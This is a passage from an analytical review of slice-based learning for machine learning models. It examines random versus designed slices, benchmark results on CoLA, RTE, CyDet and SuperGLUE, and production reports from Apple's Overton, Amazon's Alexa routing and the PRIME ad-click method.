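Designed slices produced larger slice gains than random slices on ANTIQUE and Quora, and Penha and Hauff report that both differences are statistically significant. They conclude that careful design is worthwhile and that ensemble learning cannot explain the whole benefit, which is a fair reading of these two datasets. But random slices achieved 80% of the designed slices' average gain on ANTIQUE and 58% on Quora, and they did far better on MSDialog.

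The paper is not entirely clear about which slices the random columns cover. They probably cover the designed slices, because the largest slice gain on MSDialog was eight times the overall gain, whereas a random half of the test questions should gain about as much as the whole set. If so, the version with random slices improved on hard kinds of question that its own slices did not identify.

### Three explanations

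The extra components could help because the slicing functions supply useful knowledge, because the experts work as an ensemble, or just because the model has more parameters.

If knowledge of the slices helps, designed slices should beat random ones, and the gains should appear mainly on the slices that the engineer named. The slice gains on ANTIQUE and Quora fit this prediction, but the results on MSDialog contradict it. Gains should also be larger where the indicator recognises the slice accurately, since the model can then use the right expert. Penha and Hauff found no statistically significant correlation between the indicator's accuracy and the gains.

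An **ensemble** is a group of models whose predictions are combined so that some of their individual errors cancel. Suppose that k predictors each have an error variance of σ², and that the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The variance of their average is then:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Averaging ten predictors reduces the variance by 45% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by only 9% if the correlation is 0.9. In the second case, ten more predictors would raise the reduction to just 9.5%. Slice experts share a backbone, so their errors are probably highly correlated, and any ensemble effect should be modest and level off quickly.

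If this explanation is right, random slices should help as long as each expert sees enough data, which is consistent with both the levelling off at about ten slices and the worse results with very small ones. The explanation also fits how the attention step should behave. No feature of a question can predict whether a random function selected it, so the best possible indicator for a random half gives every question a 50% chance of membership. Membership predictions then cannot favour one random slice over another, so the original attention formula weights their experts by confidence alone.

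Ensembles should also make results vary less between training runs, but the evidence for this is mixed. With random slices, the standard deviation fell by half or more on ANTIQUE and Quora, but more than doubled on MANtIS and rose from 0.002 to 0.011 on MSDialog.

The third explanation is **extra parameters**. Penha and Hauff mention that the model for MANtIS grew from 110 million to 116 million. If size explains the results, a plain BERT with 6 million more parameters should do as well as either slice-aware version, and which examples each expert sees should make no difference. They did not train such a model. An increase of about 5% seems a weak explanation, particularly because most of an expert's parameters are redundant when the task has a yes-or-no answer, but only a direct comparison could rule it out.

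### Which slices gained most

Penha and Hauff also tested whether the gain on a slice correlated with the slice's size, the accuracy of the membership predictions or the baseline's MAP on the slice. Only the baseline's MAP had a statistically significant correlation with the gain, averaging 0.504 over the datasets. They take this as a sign that engineers should write slicing functions for the baseline's failures.

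A positive correlation between the gain and the baseline's score means that slices on which BERT already did well gained more, which is the opposite of what their advice assumes. The advice would follow from a correlation of −0.504. They may have left out a minus sign, or correlated the gain with the baseline's error instead of its score, but it is unclear from the paper which.

Even a negative correlation between baseline score and gain would be weak evidence that slice knowledge helps. The gain is the new score minus the baseline score, so a slice on which the baseline did badly by chance will tend to show a gain even if nothing has improved. Weak slices also have more room to improve under any method. Showing that designed slices help weak areas in particular would require a more strongly negative correlation with designed slices than with random ones.

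### A control that separates the explanations

The random slices in this experiment also differed from the designed ones in number and size. There were always ten random slices, each holding half the data. The number of designed slices depended on the dataset, and every threshold-based one held less than half the data. Larger slices give each expert more training examples, which may have favoured the random version.

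A cleaner control would pair each designed slicing function with a random one that selects the same number of training examples. Both versions of the model would have the same expert size, losses and other settings, and both would be scored on the designed slices.

| Model | More parameters | Several experts | Knowledge of slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backbone | No | No | No |
| Enlarged backbone of equal total size | Yes | No | No |
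| Experts on size-matched random slices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts on designed slices | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each model adds one component to the model in the row above, so the difference between neighbouring rows estimates what that component contributes. An indicator can learn to recognise a designed slice but not a random one, which complicates comparisons between the two. A further test could use slices that are easy to recognise but irrelevant to the task, such as questions with an even number of words, to see whether they also improve results.

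The comparison would also need more than five runs. The standard deviation between runs is typically 0.010 in the ranking results, so detecting a true difference of 0.010 in MAP four times out of five would take about 16 runs of each model.

No later study of slice-based learning appears to have made this comparison. Wang and colleagues tested their mixture of attentions on CoLA, running each model five times, but included neither random slices nor a plain model of the same total size. The other Amazon study compared slice-based learning with upsampling, which repeats rare examples, but it also had no random slices.

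*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) later used placebo slices in auditing, to test a correction to measured scores rather than a training method. In three question-answering settings, the correction helped far less on placebo slices than on the slices it was meant for.

### Random experts in other designs

In similar controls on other kinds of expert model, random division does much worse than it did for Penha and Hauff. *Scalable Transfer Learning with Expert Models* (2020) describes image models that specialise in different branches of a large labelled collection, such as particular kinds of object. A simple procedure chooses the most suitable expert for each new task. As a control, the researchers trained 240 experts on random subsets of the same sizes. These random experts did about as well as the original general model. On tasks with natural images, the specialised experts beat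 the random ones by 2.7% when each expert was a set of small added layers and by 4.7% when it was a whole retrained model.

*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) reports an even clearer difference for language models. It compares eight combined models, each trained on text from one domain, with eight trained on random portions of the same text. With 125 million parameters per model, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 19.8 for the domain experts, 24.7 for the random ones and 22.5 for a single ordinary model. The order was the same at all three larger sizes. Both groups of eight had the same number of parameters, so neither size nor averaging can explain the domain experts' advantage over the random ones.

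These results show that meaningful divisions can matter a great deal, but the experiments differ greatly from slice-based learning. Each random language model trained separately on an eighth of the text for half the training budget. In the ranking experiment, each random expert saw half the data and shared a backbone that saw all of it. An arbitrary division does much less harm under those conditions.

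A recent test is closer in structure because its experts sit inside one network. *SpecDrop* (Wang and Lei, 2026) split part of an image model into 20 parallel branches and assigned each to one broad category, such as flowers. For a given image, the assigned branch gets about 11% of the weight and each of the others about 5%. On CIFAR-100, a test of small images in 100 classes, this model reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for the same branches with equal weights. On two language tasks, where a single piece of training material could span several categories, any gain was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

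The model must be given the correct category of every new image, whereas slice-based learning predicts slice membership. Wang and Lei therefore gave the same information to an ordinary network by ruling out all answers outside the category. That network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was even higher, at 85.2%. Ruling out answers helps because each category contains only a few of the possible ones. Most slices don't narrow the answers in this way. For example, knowing that a sentence is a question does not rule out either answer about whether it is grammatical.

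## Benchmark results in language and vision

Random slices can also raise a score, so a gain on a benchmark doesn't prove that knowledge of the slices caused it. Benchmarks still show how large the gains are and whether overall scores fall. Chen and colleagues used three tasks, each with designed slices.

| Task | Question for the model | Slices |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 11: one each for "who", "what", "where", "when", "and", "but" and "or"; repeated articles; fewer than five words; ending in a verb; ending in an adverb |
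| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 10: prepositions of time; prepositions of possession; comparatives; quantifiers such as "all" in either text; quantifiers in the second text; negations; a long or short first text; a long or short second text |
| CyDet | Does this video frame show a cyclist? | 9: frames in which an object detector finds a bench, truck, car, bus, person, traffic light, fire hydrant, stop sign or bicycle |

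The experiments compare slice-based learning with a plain model, hard parameter sharing, the manual version that multiplies the losses of weak slices, and a mixture of experts. The manual version counts a slice as weak if the plain model scores at least 5 points lower there than overall. Every method starts from a backbone trained on the task and trains for a fixed number of further passes.

The table shows overall scores averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. CoLA scores are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are F1 scores.

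| Method | CoLA | RTE | CyDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 57.8 (1.3) | 67.0 (1.6) | 39.4 (5.4) |
| Hard parameter sharing | 57.4 (2.1) | 67.9 (1.8) | 37.4 (3.6) |
| Manual | 57.9 (1.2) | 69.4 (1.8) | 36.9 (4.2) |
| Mixture of experts | 57.2 (0.9) | 69.2 (1.5) | Out of memory |
| Slice-based learning | 58.3 (0.7) | 69.5 (0.8) | 40.9 (3.9) |

Slice-based learning has the highest overall score on every task, but its lead over the plain model is clear only on RTE, where the gain of 2.5 points is about three times its standard error across runs. The gain is 0.5 points on CoLA, with a standard error of 0.7, and 1.5 points on CyDet, with a standard error of 3.0. These results support the claim that the method does not lower the overall score by much, but they are only weak evidence that it raises the score.

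On RTE, the manual version and the mixture of experts both come within 0.3 points of slice-based learning. This result supports using information about slices, but gives little reason to prefer slice experts to larger loss weights.

The slice lifts favour the method more.

| Method | CoLA average | CoLA largest | RTE average | RTE largest | CyDet average | CyDet largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
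| Hard parameter sharing | 1.1 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 12.7 | −0.7 | 6.3 |
| Manual | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 10.7 | −1.7 | 6.3 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.3 | 20.0 | 3.9 | 10.9 | – | – |
| Slice-based learning | 2.5 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 |

Slice-based learning has the highest average lift on all three tasks. Its largest lift on a single slice exceeds the other models' only on CyDet, since the mixture of experts gained more on one CoLA slice and hard parameter sharing gained more on one RTE slice. On CyDet, hard parameter sharing and the manual version lowered both the average slice score and the overall score, contrary to Chen and colleagues' statement that every slice-aware model largely improves on the plain one.

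The largest lift is a poor guide to what an engineer should expect, because it is the best of 9 to 11 results. Suppose a method had no real effect, and chance changed each of 11 slice scores with a standard deviation of 6 points. The largest rise would typically be 9 or 10 points. A lift of 19 points would be unlikely from chance alone, but it would probably still overstate the true gain. The paper doesn't report the slice sizes or how much slice scores vary between runs, so a reader can't work out how much of each lift is due to chance.

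Chen and colleagues describe hard parameter sharing and the manual version as much more variable from run to run than their own method. Slice-based learning has the smallest spread on CoLA and RTE, but not on CyDet. But with five runs each, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times another for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the largest ratio on any task is 3.0.

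A conference reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper called the gains modest, noted that some were well within a standard deviation of the baselines, and found it very odd that the main table had no scores for individual slices. The reviewer did not think these problems were fatal. After Chen and colleagues replied, all the reviewers agreed that the conference should accept the paper.

### The headline claims

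According to the abstract, the method improves on the baselines by up to 19.0 F1 on slices and 4.6 F1 overall. The introduction also reports an overall gain of 2.3 F1 on CyDet. All three numbers appear in the results, but with different meanings.

| Claim | What the number measures | Largest gain of the claimed kind on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 19.0 F1 on a slice | Largest slice lift on CoLA, in Matthews correlation | 15.6 F1 (CyDet) |
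| 4.6 F1 overall | Average slice lift on RTE | 2.5 F1 (RTE) |
| 2.3 F1 overall on CyDet | Average slice lift on CyDet | 1.5 F1 (CyDet) |

Using the wrong unit matters because a one-point gain in Matthews correlation usually reflects a smaller improvement than a one-point gain in F1. If half the sentences in a slice are grammatical, and a model is equally accurate on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, its F1 equals its accuracy a, while its Matthews correlation is 2a − 1. Raising accuracy from 70% to 79.5% would add 19 points of Matthews correlation but only 9.5 points of F1.

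The two errors about overall scores substitute the average lift on slices for the overall gain, which makes the method look better. They also obscure the difference between improving a model on a slice and improving it overall, a distinction the method depends on.

The published version by Chen and colleagues has the same results table and repeats all three claims. The abstract on the conference's web page correctly gives the slice gain as "19.0 points" but still calls 4.6 an overall gain in F1. The published text refers readers to "Appendix ??". The appendix, with the slicing functions and the results for each slice, is in the preprint.

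### Slices that got worse

That appendix charts the change on every slice for every method. On CoLA, both slice-based learning and the mixture of experts did worse than the plain model on sentences ending in an adverb. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. That is plausible because few sentences end in an adverb, and both methods train an expert only on the sentences a slicing function selects. Training scores for the slice would help to confirm this explanation, but the paper doesn't report them.

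On RTE, slice-based learning improved scores on every slice except the one for common negations, where the score fell by less than a point. A drop that small could easily be chance. But it seems a specialised rule should help with negation, since a single "not" can change whether one text follows from another.

It is hard to say what either slice contained, because neither function would select any sentences as printed. The function for negations never returns true. The one for adverbs compares a part-of-speech tag with "ADVERB", but spaCy, the language library it calls, uses the tag "ADV".

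On CyDet, the largest gains came on frames with a bench or a bus. Chen and colleagues suggest the model may use these objects as clues to whether a cyclist is present. If so, it has learned something about the places in the videos that may not help on streets where benches and cyclists don't appear together.

### Where the language slices came from

Most of the language slices follow an error analysis by another research group, which reduces the risk that Chen and colleagues picked slices to suit their method. They added the four slices for text length in RTE after their own error analysis. At least one of those probably contains very few examples, because it selects cases where the second text has more than 100 words, and in RTE the second text is normally a single sentence.

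The paper suggests that overall scores rose because the slices represent known errors, but the slices are only loosely tied to those errors. The error analysis used artificial test sentences, made for example by swapping one preposition for another, while the slicing functions select ordinary sentences that contain similar words. A model that fails when "before" is replaced with "after" may still do well on most sentences containing either word. The appendix gives only the change in each slice's score relative to the plain model, so readers can't tell which slices were weak to begin with.

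This limits what the benchmarks show about the method's intended use, in which an engineer finds and repairs a slice where the model fails. The 2.5-point lift on CoLA is an average over slices that may have needed help and slices that may not have.

### A small test set and a single video clip

The clearest overall gain is on RTE, the smallest language test set. Five runs with different random seeds measure how much the result depends on the training process, but if every run uses the same 275 test examples, they don't measure whether the gain would hold on other sentences. Treating F1 roughly as accuracy, 2.5 points is about seven more correct answers. For a single pair of models, a difference of seven would be statistically significant only if the models gave different answers on about a dozen examples or fewer. Averaging over five runs removes some of the random differences, so the evidence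 is a little stronger than this suggests, but the gain is still less certain than the spread between runs implies.

CyDet has a more serious problem, which is that neighbouring validation and test frames must be nearly identical. Chen and colleagues set aside one video clip for evaluation and split it into batches of five frames, assigned alternately to validation and testing. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for video, each batch lasts a sixth of a second. Choosing a model's settings on the validation frames is therefore almost the same as choosing them on the test frames, which can inflate the scores of all the methods.

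A single clip also contains far less information than its number of frames suggests. If n frames come in runs of m similar ones, and the correlation between errors within a run is ρ, the clip is worth about this many independent frames:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 test frames in runs of 50 and a correlation of 0.8 between frames in the same run, the effective sample size is about 25, and it is smaller still for each slice. All the frames with a bus could show the same bus, so an improvement on that slice might only mean that the model handled one vehicle better.

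None of the models was good at the task. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 40 means that the model misses 60% of the frames with a cyclist and that 60% of its detections are false alarms.

The detector that defines the CyDet slices may also explain part of the gain. A cyclist in this dataset is a person plus a bicycle, and two of the nine slicing functions check whether an existing detector finds a person or a bicycle. Training the slice indicators to predict those outputs therefore also trains the backbone to recognise people and bicycles. Hard parameter sharing has no indicators, so its backbone doesn't get this extra training. Chen and colleagues could have tested for this by training a plain model, without slice experts, to predict the detector's outputs alongside the main task. If that model did as well as the slice-aware one, the gain on CyDet would come from the detector's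 outputs rather than from extra capacity for the slices.

### SuperGLUE

Chen and colleagues also worked with practitioners who were competing on SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language tasks with hidden test answers. They used BERT-large, the same model as in earlier submissions, and report these gains:

- **CB**, about whether a text commits its author to a claim: 3.8 points of F1 and 2.8 points of accuracy.
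- **COPA**, about choosing the more plausible cause or effect: 2.4 points of accuracy.
- **WiC**, about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences: 2.5 points of accuracy.

The combined score rose by 2.7 points. The test answers are hidden, so it is harder to tune a model to the test set than in the three tasks above. But the test sets for CB, COPA and WiC have 250, 500 and 1,400 examples, so the accuracy gains amount to about 7, 12 and 35 more correct answers. Chen and colleagues also report no repeated runs.

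It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from slicing. The Stanford AI Lab's own post on the submission describes three techniques, using WiC as the example. Labelling functions assign answers by rule, for instance by checking whether the two sentences share a three-word phrase that includes the target word. Transformation functions create new examples, such as copies of a sentence with "Sunday" changed to other days of the week. Slicing functions mark subsets, such as cases where the target word is a noun. Together the techniques raised the score by 4.0 points over a reproduced baseline, and the post has no separate figure for slicing.

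Chen and colleagues attribute a gain of 2.7 points to slice-based learning, but don't explain how this relates to the 4.0 figure or whether they switched off the other two techniques. SuperGLUE weights every task equally and averages the two metrics for CB. With the six tasks that the Stanford AI Lab lists, the gains on the three tasks the paper reports (CB, COPA and WiC) therefore add about 1.4 points to the combined score. The rest of the 2.7 points must come from tasks for which the paper gives no results.

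### Slices made from labelling rules

Weak supervision trains a model on labels from imperfect rules or other cheap sources instead of careful human annotation. Chen and colleagues used two datasets to compare their method with data programming, the technique in the synthetic tests that estimates how reliable each rule is. For Spouses, the model must decide whether a news article describes two people as married, and for CDR, whether a medical abstract describes a chemical as causing a disease.

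Each dataset's existing labelling rules served as slicing functions, so each slice contained the examples to which a rule applied. Data programming still supplied the probabilistic training labels. The slice-aware model raised F1 from 41.9 to 42.8 on Spouses and from 56.4 to 57.7 on CDR, with gains of up to 15.9 on individual slices.

The overall gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs. Chen and colleagues attribute them to their model's ability to use the features of each text, while data programming uses only which rules applied. But data programming normally ends by training an ordinary model on the estimated labels, and this model uses the text too. If their baseline included that step, access to the text can't explain the difference. Slicing might still help by letting the model treat examples differently depending on which rule labelled them, which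 is useful when some rules are worse than others.

### Mixture of attentions

A different group, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, compared a baseline, the original slice-based learning and six versions of their own design, the mixture of attentions, which adds a second attention mechanism based on a learned prototype of each slice. Each version combines the two mechanisms by either addition or multiplication, and chooses slices with no sampling, soft sampling or hard sampling.

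Wang and colleagues first tested their models on CoLA, with slices for long sentences and questions. These models were much weaker than those of Chen and colleagues, probably because Wang and colleagues trained a small network on BERT's features without fine-tuning BERT itself. Their baseline's Matthews correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.578 for the plain model in the 2019 tests.

The second task was intent detection, or working out what a user wants from a request to a voice assistant. It had 64 possible intents and 5,124 test requests, with slices for short requests and for requests containing "time" or "email". The table shows the average lift across slices over the baseline, in points.

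| Version | CoLA, F1 | CoLA, Matthews | Intent, accuracy | Intent, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original slice-based learning | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Addition | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Multiplication | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Addition, soft sampling | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Multiplication, soft sampling | 7.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Addition, hard sampling | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Multiplication, hard sampling | 4.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

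Wang and colleagues report an average Matthews correlation lift of 8.0 points on CoLA for addition with hard sampling. But their slice scores rise from 0.18 to 0.28 and from 0.22 to 0.26, an average lift of 7.0 points. All their other CoLA averages match the reported slice scores.

The original method's results roughly match those from 2019. On CoLA, its overall Matthews correlation was 0.23, one point below the baseline, and each slice gained two points. On intent detection, overall accuracy rose from 74.13% to 74.22%, and accuracy on each of the three slices rose by two points.

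On CoLA, the ranking of methods depends on the metric. None of the six new versions beats the original method's average slice lift in F1, though one equals it, but four beat it in Matthews correlation. For long sentences, the original method raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.71 but Matthews correlation only from 0.18 to 0.20. F1 can rise just because a model answers "grammatical" more often, so Matthews correlation is the more reliable measure, and by that measure the original method seems to have helped long sentences very little.

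Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that the mixture of attentions beats the baseline by an average of up to 9% on slices and the original method by up to 6%. Both figures are differences in points, and they come from different versions of the mixture and different metrics. The 9-point figure is the lift in F1 for the version that uses multiplication without sampling, and the original method achieves the same lift. The 6-point figure is the lift in Matthews correlation for the version that uses addition with hard sampling, minus the original method's lift of 2.0. It falls to 5 points once the average is corrected.

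On intent detection, all eight models have an overall accuracy between 74.03% and 74.40%, a difference of about 19 requests out of 5,124. The version that uses multiplication without sampling had the largest slice gain, from 73% to 80% on short requests. That slice has 122 test requests, so the gain is about nine requests. The same version lost a percentage point on requests containing "time". The six new versions raised slice accuracy by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the original method.

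Multiplication without sampling is the most promising of the six versions, since it equals or beats the original method in every column of the table. But Wang and colleagues compared the versions on the test data, which biases the results in favor of whichever scored best, and they don't report how much scores varied across their five runs on CoLA. A fair test would choose that version in advance and run it on new data.

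### Larger models and newer benchmarks

These benchmarks no longer separate the best language models. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a historical page on a benchmark-tracking site, describes SuperGLUE as effectively retired since late 2022. Top SuperGLUE scores levelled off at about 91.3, and developers of leading models do not submit to the official leaderboard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models now reach the ceiling within months on evaluations meant to stay difficult for years.

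The backbones are equally dated. The largest one tested was BERT-large, with about 340 million parameters, so the results do not show whether slice experts would help a current large model. A stronger backbone may already handle questions or negations well enough that an expert adds little. Or its features may separate the classes within a slice more cleanly, which would make a simple linear expert more useful.

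Applying the method to a model that writes text would also require changes. The original attention formula requires one yes-or-no score from each expert, but a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands. This makes the unsolved problem of measuring an expert's confidence across several classes much harder. An engineer could avoid the problem by using the language model only as a backbone for a yes-or-no task, but that requires access to the model's internal features, which companies that offer their models only as an online service usually don't provide.

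## Reports from production systems

Slice experts need access to a model's internal features, which companies have when they train their own models. Apple and Amazon have published results from adding slice experts to their systems. Their reports cover real requests in realistic proportions, which benchmarks rarely do. But outsiders cannot check the private data, and companies choose which results to publish.

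### Apple's Overton

*Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Apple engineers use to build, monitor and improve models. One product built with it answers factual questions such as "how tall is the president of the united states?" The model has to find the names in the question, recognise that it asks about height, and work out which person it concerns, which is an example of disambiguation.

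Engineers work on slices in three steps:

1. They tag a group of examples, such as questions about nutrition. Overton then reports metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall for each tag.
2. If they also mark the tag as a slice, Overton gives the model a little extra capacity for it and trains the model to recognise new inputs that belong to it.
3. They look for the cause of errors in the slice, then correct labels or add examples.

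Engineers can monitor a subset using only its tags, without changing the model. Ré and colleagues write that production applications commonly have hundreds of important subsets. A subset with only 0.1% of queries can matter a great deal if it corresponds to a feature shown in an advertisement.

One production system reportedly gained over 50 points of F1 on a slice of complex but rare disambiguations, using the same training data. Because the data didn't change, new labels or examples can't explain the gain. The starting score must have been below 50, so the earlier model was doing badly on this slice. A gain that large is unlikely to be chance, even if the slice had only a few dozen test examples.

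However, Ré and colleagues report this result in only one sentence. They don't give the two scores or the size of the slice, or say whether they changed the model in other ways. They report a gain on no other slice, so this one may be the best of many. Ré was also an author of the original paper on slice-based learning, so this is not an independent test.

Applications built with Overton also made 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer errors than earlier production systems, according to the paper's abstract. This figure reflects everything that changed when Overton replaced an older system. Overton trains one model on all the tasks together, searches for good settings automatically, and gets 80% to 99% of its training labels from weak supervision. The paper's results table lists error reductions of 1.7, 2.9, 3.6 and 5.6 times for four products, so the abstract's range leaves out the two largest.

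Fixing a rare slice alone could not produce reductions like these. If an old system got 10% of queries wrong and a slice held 0.1% of queries, fixing every error in the slice would lower the error rate to 9.9% at best. A 1.7-fold reduction would lower it to 5.9%.

A later test in Overton isolated the effect of a different remedy for rare disambiguations. *Bootleg* (2020) describes a model that works out which person, place or thing a name refers to, using both the text and information about types and relations, such as which people are politicians and which towns are in Oklahoma. Adding the model's learned features to an Overton system multiplied F1 on rare cases by 1.08 in English, 1.17 in Spanish, 1.05 in French and 1.03 in German. Apple's policy of withholding raw scores would explain why both reports give so little detail, but *Bootleg* identifies its partner only as a large technology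 company.

On Wikipedia text, where the raw scores are available, the Bootleg model reached an F1 of 68.5 on names of things it had never seen in training, compared with 18.5 for a model that used only the text. Better information can therefore raise F1 by 50 points on rare disambiguations without slice experts.

### Rare requests to Alexa

Amazon's report is much more detailed. Wang and colleagues took the Alexa model that routes requests to applications and added 20 slices for rare intents, plus a base slice. They compared the slice-aware model with the plain model and with upsampling, in offline tests on requests logged from live traffic.

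The table shows each model's accuracy relative to the plain model's accuracy on all intents, in percentage points.

| Model | All intents | Rare intents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0 (over 99% accurate) | −1.41 |
| Plain model with upsampling | 0.00 | −1.47 |
| Slice-based learning | +0.01 | −1.30 |
| Slice-based learning with upsampling | +0.01 | −1.37 |

On the rare intents, slice-based learning beat the plain model by 0.11 points and upsampling by 0.17. The gain over the plain model is small but seems repeatable. The gain was 0.10 points in a separate test of attention formulas, and adding slice experts to the upsampled model also gained 0.10. The 0.11-point gain removes about 5% to 8% of the plain model's errors on these intents, as this metric counts them. Wang and colleagues consider a gain of 0.1 points significant because the system handles so many requests each day.

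Upsampling lowered accuracy on 12 of the 20 intents, by an average of 2.41 points, while slice-based learning lowered it on only 5, by an average of 0.21. One intent, on which accuracy fell by 21.21 points, accounts for most of the total drop from upsampling. That fall may reflect just seven requests out of 33, since 7/33 is 21.21%. Without this intent, the average drop from upsampling is 0.70 points, still larger than for slice-based learning.

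The benefits of slice-based learning are just as concentrated. Accuracy rose on eight intents. The largest gain, 1.98 points, was on the only intent where the plain model was weak, with accuracy between 72% and 75%. The next largest gain was 0.42 points. With every intent weighted equally, average accuracy rose by 0.08 points, but without the weak intent it fell by 0.02 points. Accuracy did not change on the five rarest intents, each with fewer than 1,000 test requests. The plain model was already above 96% on all five, so there was little room to improve.

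These results are better evidence that slice experts avoid the damage from upsampling than that they improve performance on rare requests in general. Even the comparison with upsampling is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues don't say how often they repeated the rare examples, and a different rate might have worked better. They also added random noise to the features of rare requests but don't say whether they did the same for the plain and upsampled models.

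Wang and colleagues worry about the model's size with 200 slices, but they argue that the method would still be valuable because upsampling gives engineers no way to inspect failures on particular slices. But engineers can tag and score groups of requests with an upsampled model too, as they do in Overton.

### Agreement with the existing router

The accuracy in these tests is replication accuracy, which compares the model's choices with those of the router already in production:

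replication accuracy = requests on which the two agree / all requests

The existing router, which combines a learned model with hand-written rules, can send a request to the wrong application. When it does, a new model gets credit for copying the mistake, not for correcting it.

Suppose the existing router is right 95% of the time and a new model agrees with it on 98% of requests. The new model's true accuracy is 97% if it is right on all the remaining 2%, and 93% if it is wrong on all of them and the existing router is right. Raising agreement to 98.1% narrows this range to 93.1–96.9%. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in agreement, about the size of the gain at Amazon, therefore doesn't show whether more users reached the right application.

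Agreement is more useful as a check that an update won't disrupt a working product. *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (2022) says copying a rule-based router is simple and good for robustness, but warns that the copy may not generalise much beyond the rules. It also discusses the alternative of training the router to increase user satisfaction. This addresses the real goal, but errors in estimating the effect of new choices can cause unexpected behaviour.

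Amazon researchers later used the same metric to test a remedy that changes the data instead of the model. In *Data Augmentation for Improving Tail-traffic Robustness in Skill-routing for Dialogue Systems* (2023), Wu, Sheikholeslami and colleagues generated artificial requests for rare intents. Agreement rose on 51 of the 63 intents with fewer than 10,000 examples. Plain upsampling also helped, but less; in the 2021 test it had lowered the average. Wu and colleagues name slice-aware routing as one of the two closest earlier approaches but did not compare their method with it.

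### Competing gradients

Amazon's engineers could pick rare intents from an existing list, but in advertising it is less obvious which groups of users, advertisements and websites need separate treatment. *PRIME* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting ad clicks that learns how to assign inputs to experts, so nobody has to specify the slices.

A typical click model turns information about the user, the advertisement and the setting into features, then passes them to the same final network for every example. Yao and colleagues use gradients to argue that different subgroups pull this network's parameters in different directions. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the parameters increases the loss fastest, so training moves them the opposite way.

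1. If subgroup i holds a share wᵢ of the examples and its loss has the gradient gᵢ, the gradient of the average loss is g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ.
2. A training step changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is a small step size.
3. The loss on subgroup i then changes by approximately −η(gᵢ · g), which expands to:

−η [wᵢ|gᵢ|² + Σⱼ wⱼ|gᵢ||gⱼ| cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)], summed over the other subgroups j

The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. A subgroup's own gradient always helps lower its loss, but the other subgroups' gradients can raise it. Suppose one subgroup holds 10% of the examples and another holds 90%, and both gradients have length 1.

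| Cosine | Change in loss, small subgroup | Change in loss, large subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.55η | −0.95η |
| 0 | −0.10η | −0.90η |
| −0.2 | +0.08η | −0.88η |

Even a mild conflict makes the small subgroup worse, while the large one hardly notices.

Yao and colleagues define the total cost of sharing as the average extra loss that subgroups suffer because they all use the same parameters:

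cost = Σᵢ wᵢ [Lᵢ(θ\*) − Lᵢ(θᵢ\*)]

Here θ\* is the best shared set of parameters and θᵢ\* is the best set for subgroup i alone. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero if one set is best for every subgroup. It leaves out the benefit of sharing. Parameters fitted only to a small subgroup would be based on few examples and might do worse on new data.

To look for competition in practice, Yao and colleagues used Avazu, a public advertising dataset. They trained four kinds of model and grouped examples by website category, app category, device type and hour. They computed the cosines between the groups' gradients, and repeated this for random groups with the same sizes and click rates. The average cosine was lower for the real groups in all four models, by 0.23 to 0.37.

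This is good evidence that the groups need different updates. It doesn't prove that any group is harmed, because the small subgroup in the example above still improves when the cosine is 0. The measured gradients may also differ from those used in training, because the groups contained equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks and the models had already finished training.

### Experts for unnamed subgroups

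PRIME keeps the original model and adds 32 small experts in four sets of eight. Each expert compresses the input features to 16 numbers and produces a correction to the original model's logit. A router in each set uses the same features to decide how much weight each expert gets. The method then works as follows:

1. Add each expert's correction to the original logit and convert the result to a probability.
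2. Average these probabilities within each set, using the router's weights, and then average the four sets.
3. Average the result equally with the original model's probability.

Suppose the original model predicts a 10% chance of a click, which is a logit of −2.20. For simplicity, assume one set with two experts. The first has a correction of +1 and a weight of 0.8, and the second a correction of −0.5 and a weight of 0.2. Adding each correction to the logit gives probabilities of 23.2% and 6.3%, with a weighted average of 19.8%. The final prediction is halfway between 10% and 19.8%, or about 15%.

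All corrections start at zero, so predictions match the original model's when training begins. The router and experts learn only from whether users clicked. A small adjustment to the router's weights makes it less likely to send nearly everything to one expert.

PRIME resembles slice-based learning in using small experts on shared features, with weights that depend on the input. The main differences are these:

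| | Slice-based learning | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the groups | An engineer, with slicing functions | The router, during training |
| What trains an expert | Examples in its slice, plus the loss on the final answer | All examples, according to the router's weights |
| What an expert produces | A feature vector | A correction to the original logit |
| Role of the general model | A base expert competes for weight | The original prediction always gets half the weight |

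Unlike slice experts, PRIME's experts learn residuals in the ordinary sense, because each adds a correction to an existing prediction. The fixed weight of one half also limits the damage from an overconfident expert.

But PRIME gives engineers no way to request better results on a particular slice. Its router and experts minimise the same average loss as the rest of the model, so a very rare subgroup has little influence on them. Slice-based learning reserves an expert for every slice an engineer names, however rare.

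### How much the routing contributes

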